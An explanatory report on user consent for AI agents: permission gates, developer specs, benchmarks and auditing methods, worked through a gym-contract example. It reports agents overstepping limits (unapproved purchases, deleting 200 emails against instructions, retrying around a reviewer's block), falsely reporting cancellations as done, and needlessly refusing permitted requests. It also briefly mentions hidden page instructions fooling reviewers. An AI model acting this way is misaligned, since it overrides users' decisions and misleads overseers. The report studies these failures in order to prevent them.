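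CIGAsk, the method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), scores the timing and quality of an agent's questions separately. It rewards each question for how well it draws out the missing fact, then adds a bonus at the end that depends on whether the agent was right to ask.

These methods train agents to find out what the user wants, which is different from getting permission. An agent may be 99 percent sure that the user would accept the gym contract and still have no authority to sign it. A reward based on information then gives it almost no reason to ask. If the reward is the increase in the log probability of the correct result, asking could earn at most about 0.01.

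Two other projects reward the agent more directly for asking permission. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checked whether the agent requested confirmation and whether it used the sensitive tool. When a request was ambiguous, the agent had to get confirmation before using such a tool. This rule is simple to score, but it depends on someone having marked the right tools as sensitive.

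*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) presents SURE-Act, a method that leaves the main model unchanged and trains a separate controller to choose whether the agent next asks the user, searches for information, takes a reversible action or commits to an irreversible one. To train the controller, the researchers saved the situation at a decision point and tried the alternatives from there. At the gym's checkout, one copy of the agent might ask the user, another might look up the cancellation terms and a third might click. This requires a simulation that can rewind, which a real gym's website can't do. The researchers also measured the probability that an irreversible action went through without the required authorization.

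### What developers require of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

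In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

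OpenAI's confirmation policy, which deployed agents receive as an instruction, is firmer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it requires the model to stop and get approval before certain actions, such as making purchases or sending some kinds of messages. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two further controls for dots, its always-on agents. Users can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts.

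Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Under the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should avoid long waits for human input, for instance by finding a way to ask while it keeps working. But it should be especially cautious before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. Signing a gym contract isn't destructive in the way deleting files is, so Claude would have to apply the reasoning by analogy.

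Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If those rules require approval and the user doesn't answer, the agent must not send the gym form. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

### How often models act without approval

OpenAI has measured how much its confirmation policy helps. It put models into simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where a safe way to finish the task always existed. The OpenAI results for unauthorized transactions were:

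| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The written policy cut Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. The newer Astra did slightly better without the policy than Sol did with it, and OpenAI says it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. With the policy, Astra still made unauthorized transactions at a rate of about one in 23. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. The measure also doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click could score perfectly.

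Operator, the web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, already asked users for confirmation before critical actions, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. OpenAI reported that Operator asked in 92 percent of the test cases where it should have. That figure isn't comparable with Astra's newer one, which measures bad outcomes rather than how often the agent asked.

In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator bought groceries without asking the user, although OpenAI had designed it to get confirmation before purchases. Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, had asked it to find cheap eggs that he could have delivered. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and other charges.

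### The agent that lost its instruction

A year later, an agent ignored an explicit instruction to wait. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox.

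Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to context compaction. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the agent compresses the earlier text, and Yue's instruction was lost when it did so.

Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the chat, in which Yue asks what is going on while the agent runs a command labelled "Nuclear option". She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to her computer and shut down the processes. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also records repeated attempts to stop it remotely.

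The developer could have kept the instruction out of the text that the agent compresses, or reinserted it after each compression. Either would help, but the agent could still misread the instruction. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission for actions that nobody had approved.

Restricting the agent's access would have been safer. Yue wanted suggestions, which required permission to read her email but not to delete it. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot every instruction. A stop button should likewise cut off the agent's access directly, because a message in the chat works only if the agent obeys it.

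### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

Suppose the gym user tells the agent, "Never sign me up for more than a month without asking." For a gate to enforce this, a person or a program has to turn the sentence into a rule and check each action against it. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner's survey of 21 proposed permission systems, compares ways to do this.

Users can specify their wishes in ordinary language, by choosing from options such as "always", "once" and "never", or by writing structured rules. One system also accepts the user's own program code. Ordinary language is easiest for the user, and six of the systems allow it. Five others predict the rules from the user's request or other context, so the user doesn't have to provide any.

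The system then *derives* an internal rule from what the user specified. A model might turn the sentence about the gym into "ask if the minimum term exceeds one month". That rule would allow a monthly plan that renews until the user cancels, which is easy to miss. Showing the user the derived rule, with an example of what it allows, gives them a chance to notice the problem. A menu avoids this problem because software can convert each option into a rule exactly, but it may not include the option the user wants.

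To enforce the rule, the system can use ordinary software, ask a second model whether the action complies, or ask the user each time. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce rules without relying on a model's judgment, and eleven write them in a formally defined language. Twelve try to spare users the work of writing detailed rules. Michael and Roesner found no system that fully achieved all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, a serious gap for anyone who wants to withdraw consent.

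They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to approve every action that needed permission. Its agent mode controlled a remote browser that had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without asking. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft is harmless, but a user who picks that setting for purchases would expect to be asked every time. The companies may have changed these products since.

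### Fixed rules or a second model

Fixed rules are predictable. If a rule blocks every payment above $25 without an approval, no text on a web page can override it, and a developer can test it thousands of times and get the same result. The provider can also show a bank exactly why a payment went through.

But a software gate can apply its rules only if it has information about what each action does. Many browser agents work by clicking on parts of a page, and the command "click" alone doesn't show whether the button opens a menu or starts a year's contract. Even a gate with fixed rules may therefore need a model to label actions.

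Yan built such a gate. A model reads each tool's name, description and input format, then labels what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something. Ordinary software applies the user's rules to those labels. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies, and if the model is uncertain, the gate asks the user. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, the model's label for the main action matched the human labellers' 90 percent of the time, but its full set of action labels matched theirs only 69 percent of the time. Yan had deliberately included difficult tools. Because the gate labels tools rather than individual uses of them, it treats a $5 payment and a $493 payment alike.

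A reviewing model can assess the particular action by reading the gym's page, finding the waiver and comparing the contract with the word "free" in the request. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and fixed rules are poor at judging intent. Reviewing models also don't get tired, and Anthropic's model caught most of the dangerous commands that the company's human testers approved.

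Auto-review, a second model that checks certain actions by OpenAI's agents, seems to help weaker agents most. Tenten, a developer site, reports that in one OpenAI test, auto-review cut unintended behaviour from 22.0 to 4.3 percent for Sol and from 2.4 to 1.8 percent for Astra.

However, a reviewer can make the same mistakes as the agent, and hidden instructions on a page may fool both. OpenAI found that Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized an action, which is when consent most needs checking. The agent may also try to get around a refusal. Sol did so in 5 percent of test runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra made no such attempts.

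Long-running agents can also carry permission from one task into the next. OpenAI gave dots a series of tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6 percent of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks. With ten tasks in between, 19.7 percent of runs did. A gate can reduce this risk by cancelling each permission when its task ends.

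It is probably best to let the reviewer block an action or send it to the user, but never approve a binding action on the user's behalf. Then if the reviewer is too cautious, the user gets an unnecessary question, and if it misses something, the fixed rules still apply.

### A gate for the gym contract

The gate should control something the agent can't do without. For the gym, that is the user's card token, which the provider's software can withhold until all of these conditions hold:

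- The trusted surface, and not the agent, has recorded the user's approval.
- The approval names this gym and covers a total of at least $493 and a term of at least 12 months.
- The hash of the current terms matches the approved version, or the only change is a price rise within the user's tolerance.
- The user has signed the waiver.
- The approval has not expired, and nobody has used or revoked it.

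The reviewing model checks the final page for anything the disclosure left out, such as an extra fee. If it finds something, the gate withholds the token and the agent has to ask again. The gate should also withhold the token if its own software fails.

This works because the gym requires a card number to join. If a site doesn't require a card, another limit is needed, such as a browser control that stops the agent from submitting forms. Requiring the user to sign the waiver on their own phone also stops the agent from completing it alone, as long as the agent cannot produce the signature.

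## Auditing whether consent was valid

Even when a gate works as intended, the agent may have described the deal wrongly or the user may have misunderstood it. An audit looks for these failures by comparing what the user asked for, what the agent disclosed, what the user answered and what the agent did.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | A failure in the gym example |
|---|---|---|
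| Required questions asked | Required questions the agent asked, divided by all the questions its tasks required | The agent joins the gym without asking |
| Unnecessary questions | Questions per task that neither the task nor the user's instructions required | The agent asks again after the user has pressed "Join for at least $493" |
| Match of terms | Share of actions whose final terms are the ones the user approved | The user approved $493, but the contract comes to $529 |
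| Complete disclosure | Share of approval requests that included every material term | The request leaves out the waiver |
| Truthful report | Share of final messages that correctly describe what the agent did | "You're signed up for the free trial" |
| Complete record | Share of records from which an outsider can reconstruct the whole exchange | Nobody saved the gym's page |

The first two measures only make sense together, because an agent that asks before every click never misses a required question but asks many unnecessary ones. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks require approval, and an agent asks for it in eight of those 10 but also asks 25 unnecessary questions across the 100 tasks. It asked 80 percent of the required questions and 0.25 unnecessary questions per task.

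To check whether an action matched the approved terms, an auditor should compare every field and look for effects nobody approved. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test for business agents that does both. The test software lists the fields that differ from the correct result, then searches for extra effects such as duplicate records or changes to unrelated objects. In the gym example, such a check would find a second membership even if the first one was correct.

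### Why a completed task or a logged "yes" is not enough

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. Before the airline agent changes a booking, its policy requires it to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed." The shop's agent has a similar rule for cancellations, returns and exchanges.

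The scoring doesn't check whether the agent followed this rule. A run earns full marks if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the size of a refund. An agent that returns a customer's water bottle without asking still gets full marks if the customer wanted to return it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but defend the method because it is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

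Agents may often attempt changes without explicit consent. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs. The agent tried to change the database in 88.7 percent of them, but only 52.5 percent of all runs contained explicit permission from the customer beforehand, or about 59 percent of the runs with an attempted change. The true share may be higher, because a search for permission can miss an unusually worded yes.

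Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, rescored τ-bench runs by checking how the agent reached the result. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successful runs contained a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. The checks also covered misstated policies and unanswered questions, so many of the violations did not involve consent. GPT-5 judged the runs, including those in which it was the agent.

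*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher rate for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a later version of the test. In 48 of the 58 runs with a perfect score, the model broke a procedural rule. But one common violation, writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, does the customer no harm. An audit should therefore count missing approvals separately from other broken rules.

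A logged "yes" can also be misleading. In one τ-bench run, a customer wanted to exchange two items, and the agent suggested starting with one. The customer agreed, not knowing that the shop allows only one exchange per order, so the second item could no longer be exchanged. The log shows a question and a clear yes, but the agent hadn't mentioned the limit. Some tests can't detect this. In *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), the simulated user confirms automatically, so the test can show that the agent asked but not that it explained anything.

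One successful run is also weak evidence that the next will succeed. GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was below 25 percent. Newer models do better, but even an agent that asks for consent 95 percent of the times it should will get through eight such occasions without a miss only 66 percent of the time.

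### SovereignPA-Bench

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measures missed questions, unnecessary questions and false reports in the same test. The benchmark first appeared in July 2026, and Liu has since rebuilt it and replaced all the results. The agent books something for a user in one of 16 areas, such as gym memberships, and chooses among six options. Its instructions set a budget and list two personal details that it must ask about before sharing. In some cases it must also ask before spending more than a set amount.

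Liu wrote 192 situations and ran each in ten versions, for 1,920 booking scenarios. One version is ordinary, and each of the others makes one change, such as adding a countdown or hiding instructions to the agent in a customer review. Another 288 scenarios test whether the agent can cancel a subscription. A booking counts as successful only if the agent makes the right choice, stays within its authority, shares personal details only when necessary and with any required consent, and reports truthfully.

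The 17 models, all open-weight (anyone can download and run them), succeeded in between 2 and 82 percent of the booking scenarios. Simple rule-based programs provide a comparison:

| Program | Success | Unnecessary questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Asks exactly when required | 100% | 0 |
| Asks before every step | 100% | 2.12 |
| Never asks | 51% | 0 |

The last row is a warning about success rates, since a program that never asks still succeeds about half the time.

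More successful models asked fewer unnecessary questions (correlation −0.67). Part of this comes from the smallest models, which got stuck repeating themselves, but the correlation is still −0.56 without repeated questions. A developer therefore doesn't have to accept unnecessary questions to get a careful agent. Even so, the best model asked only 82 percent of the required questions.

In 22 percent of the ordinary bookings, the agent shared a detail without asking, even though the user had asked to be consulted about it. Across all versions, the service needed the detail in 97.9 percent of such cases, so the simulated user would have agreed. An auditor who looks only for harm would miss these cases, which are violations because the agent made a decision the user had reserved.

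Forms that requested too much data did the most damage. When Liu added two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, the agent sent an unneeded detail in 58 percent of runs, up from 2.4 percent.

In the cancellation scenarios, the platform showed agents a warning, a discount offer and a survey before they could cancel. Agents failed to cancel in 440 of these obstructed runs, and in 184 of them they told the user they had succeeded. The smallest model produced 108 of the false reports, while nine of the 17 models cancelled every time. No agent accepted a discount or pause when the user's instructions ruled them out in advance, but without that sentence, agents accepted one in 168 of 1,343 runs. Three models accounted for nearly all of these.

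Liu also tried two remedies on two of the models. A written checklist of the test's own criteria raised success by 9 points for one model and 5 for the other. A filter that removed promotional labels, reviews and optional form fields raised it by 5 and 4 points, respectively. The filter sharply reduced needless data sharing, but it couldn't make an agent ask for consent.

These results probably understate what the best current agents can do, because Liu tested no closed models and switched off reasoning, or set it to low for the two models where it couldn't be switched off. But the simulated user makes the test easier than real life, because it always answers correctly and never gets tired of questions. Liu also decided which questions were necessary, and people disagree about that, as the shoppers in the ZOZO Research study did.

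### Agents on manipulative pages

In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) tested a situation similar to the gym problem. They copied an Austrian news site and asked agents to find a sweepstake and sign up for it. Entering required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought one in all ten of their runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven.

The researchers had put card details in the prompt, which gives the agents some excuse. But the user had asked to enter a contest, and the request didn't mention paying for a newspaper. When a paywall blocked an article they were supposed to read, the same agents used free content instead of subscribing. They seem to have paid only when they saw no other way to finish the task.

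Telling an agent to check the price may not stop it from overpaying. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) altered a shop's pages so that a donation appeared in the cart or the total rose to 120 percent of the correct amount. In one condition, they instructed agents to compare the total with the items and stop if it looked wrong, but GPT-5.1 still consistently missed the inflated totals. The usual score counts such a purchase as a completed task, so they recorded safety violations separately. A gate that checks the total against the approved amount would catch this error.

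Newer closed models do better but still have trouble when a shop promotes its own favourites. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested models in nine online marketplaces where exactly one product best met each request. It then added eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and prices that leave out part of the cost until later, while keeping all the information true. Across five models, the share of runs that ended with the best product fell from 78.6 to 17.3 percent. For the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, it fell from 91.0 to 53.8 percent.

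More reasoning helped in the general store, where Sol bought the best product in 90 percent of runs at high effort, compared with 51.7 percent at low. But when the store had 2,112 products on 88 pages, Sol at high effort never found the best one in 50 runs, stopping on the first page every time. Without the sales techniques, it succeeded in 90 percent of runs.

An agent can buy the second-best laptop with the user's consent, but that consent is in question if the agent's request for approval relied on a claim it hadn't checked. For example, the agent might read one page of 88 and then ask, "Shall I buy the cheapest laptop that fits?" An auditor should therefore compare claims such as "cheapest" with the pages the agent opened.

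Li and colleagues greatly improved agents' success by giving them a fixed description of the user's request and a tool for checking the evidence before buying. In the general store, these raised the success rate of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Terra, from 11.7 to 66.7 percent. Similar advice in the prompt raised it only to 30 percent.

Sponsored listings had different effects in the two benchmarks. They cut Sol's success rate from 100 to 63.3 percent in the general store, but in Liu's test they raised purchases of the promoted option only from 11 to 12 percent. Liu's agents saw all six options at once and were told to choose the cheapest suitable one, whereas Li's standard stores had about 70 products per task. Testing in a shop with very few products may therefore fail to reveal the problem.

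### A legal test set: Loyal Agent Evals

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, takes its standard for grading agents from a contract. In the sample agreement, the provider promises loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure. A second file sets the user's limits, such as $200 per purchase. Seven rule-based scorers and a language-model judge grade the agent's replies in 47 scenarios, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. In one scenario, the agent earns a commission on some of the televisions it might recommend.

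Greenwood tested only GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and graded its written replies rather than its actions in a real shop. The model passed the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios. But a reply can pass that check with a phrase such as "Would you like me to proceed?", even if it leaves out the price. The check also passed replies where there was nothing to confirm, including one to a question about the value of a used Honda Civic.

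Greenwood had fixed the same fault in the conflict-of-interest scorer, which previously passed replies in scenarios that contained no conflict. It now marks them "not applicable", which leaves three real tests out of 47. Other audits should do the same, because a hundred water filter purchases don't show that an agent handles waivers well.

The judge failed seven of the 40 consumer replies, all for refusing requests the agent was allowed to carry out. The agent declined to value the Honda and to recommend a restaurant, saying it lacked authority. Heavy warnings about duty can make an agent less useful without making any consent more valid, so an audit should count needless refusals as well as unnecessary questions.

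### Checking real transactions after release

Real users and shops will produce situations that no test included. A provider can look for problems in five ways:

- *Replay old logs.* Give each new version of the agent the saved requests and pages, and check that it still asks where the old one did. This works only until the new version clicks on something different, because a saved page can't respond.
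- *Sample transactions.* Compare the saved terms, the disclosure, the answer and the final contract for a random set of orders.
- *Run test purchases.* Send the agent to shops with known traps, such as a free trial with a minimum term. The tester should sometimes refuse, give an unclear answer or not reply at all.
- *Interview users within a day or two.* Ask what they agreed to, what it will cost and for how long, then compare their answers with the record. "Were you happy with the purchase?" doesn't test consent.
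- *Track refunds and disputes.* Compare rates before and after each update, and for each kind of deal. A low rate is only weak evidence of consent, because people who never notice a charge don't dispute it.

Incomplete logs can make the first two methods unreliable. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's log ended before any approval, yet the scoring software counted the run as a correct success. The software's completeness checks covered only the steps in the log and did not check whether the final step was there.

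If someone deletes the last five entries from a log with chained hashes, the remaining hashes still match, so the auditor has to compare the final hash with a copy kept elsewhere. It is also better to draw the sample from the shops' or banks' lists of orders than from the provider's own records, because a sample of those records can't include an order that was never recorded.

### How many tests are enough

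If an agent violates consent at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests show no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound after a clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If an agent completes 300 tests without a consent violation, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its violation rate is just under 1 percent. At that rate, it could still place up to 1,000 orders without valid consent in every 100,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a violation, and that still allows up to 100 such orders in every 100,000. A single violation in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 percent.

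Passing a small test set is weak evidence that failures are rare. Even if all 47 of Greenwood's confirmation checks had been real tests, 47 passes would only support a failure rate below about 6 percent. The three passes on conflicts of interest are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real orders and don't all repeat the same case. For example, three hundred runs on one gym's page are good evidence about that page but not about hotel pages.

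If 2 percent of consent records are defective, a random sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one defect. If only 0.1 percent are defective, the chance drops to 14 percent. At the 2 percent rate, an auditor who misses a fifth of the defects needs to check 186 records instead of 150 to have about a 95 percent chance of finding one.

An auditor should sample rare but serious deals separately. If one order in 100 includes an injury waiver, a random sample of 150 orders will contain only one or two on average, so the auditor should draw another 150 from the orders with waivers. If any sample includes an unapproved contract, the auditor should find every other order affected by the same cause.

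### Who should run the audit

The provider should do the routine auditing because it has the logs and can check them every day. The audit team should not report to anyone whose pay depends on completed sales. A language model can review far more records than people can, but it should not be the model that made the purchases. People should recheck a random sample of its verdicts, including those where it found the consent valid.

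An outside auditor should repeat the work at least once a year and after any major change to the model. The auditor, not the provider, should choose the sample. If the provider selects and pays the auditor, it can choose a lenient one. Card networks could reduce that risk by naming acceptable auditors, since they already see disputes and can refuse to admit an agent. Regulators and consumer groups can run test purchases without the provider's cooperation, though they can't see its records.

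None of these auditors needs the user's calendar or email, because the consent record should be enough. An insufficient record is itself an audit finding.

### The gym record under audit

In this checklist, missing evidence counts as a fail. The auditor reads the gym's saved page and terms rather than relying on the agent's notes.

| Check | Evidence in the gym record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The right person approved | Fingerprint check on the user's phone | Pass |
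| The agent asked before it acted | The user answered at 12:07:48; the agent submitted the form at 12:10:33 | Pass |
| The disclosure covered every material term | The message gave the price, length, waiver and arbitration clause, and admitted the doubt about cancelling | Pass |
| The answer was a clear yes, and refusing was as easy | "Join for at least $493", one of three buttons of equal size | Pass |
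| The user understood the cost and length | "About $500 over a year" | Pass |
| The user personally signed the waiver | Signature on the user's phone at 12:10:05 | Pass |
| The final terms match the approved ones | $64 on 15 June, then $39 a month; one form submitted | Pass |
| The agent asked no unnecessary questions | Its questions concerned only the task's limits, the membership and the waiver | Pass |
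| The agent's final report was true | No copy of its last message to the user | **Fail** |
| Nobody altered or shortened the record | The hashes match, an outside timestamp covers the last entry, and the gym holds the same transaction identifier | Pass |

The failed check doesn't undo the user's consent, because the approval and the signature both came before the form. But the auditor can't tell whether the agent reported the sign-up correctly or gave the cancellation deadline, which in some states is only a few business days away. The provider can fix this by saving the final message as it appeared on the user's screen. Failing either of the first two checks would be far more serious, because it would put the consent itself in doubt.
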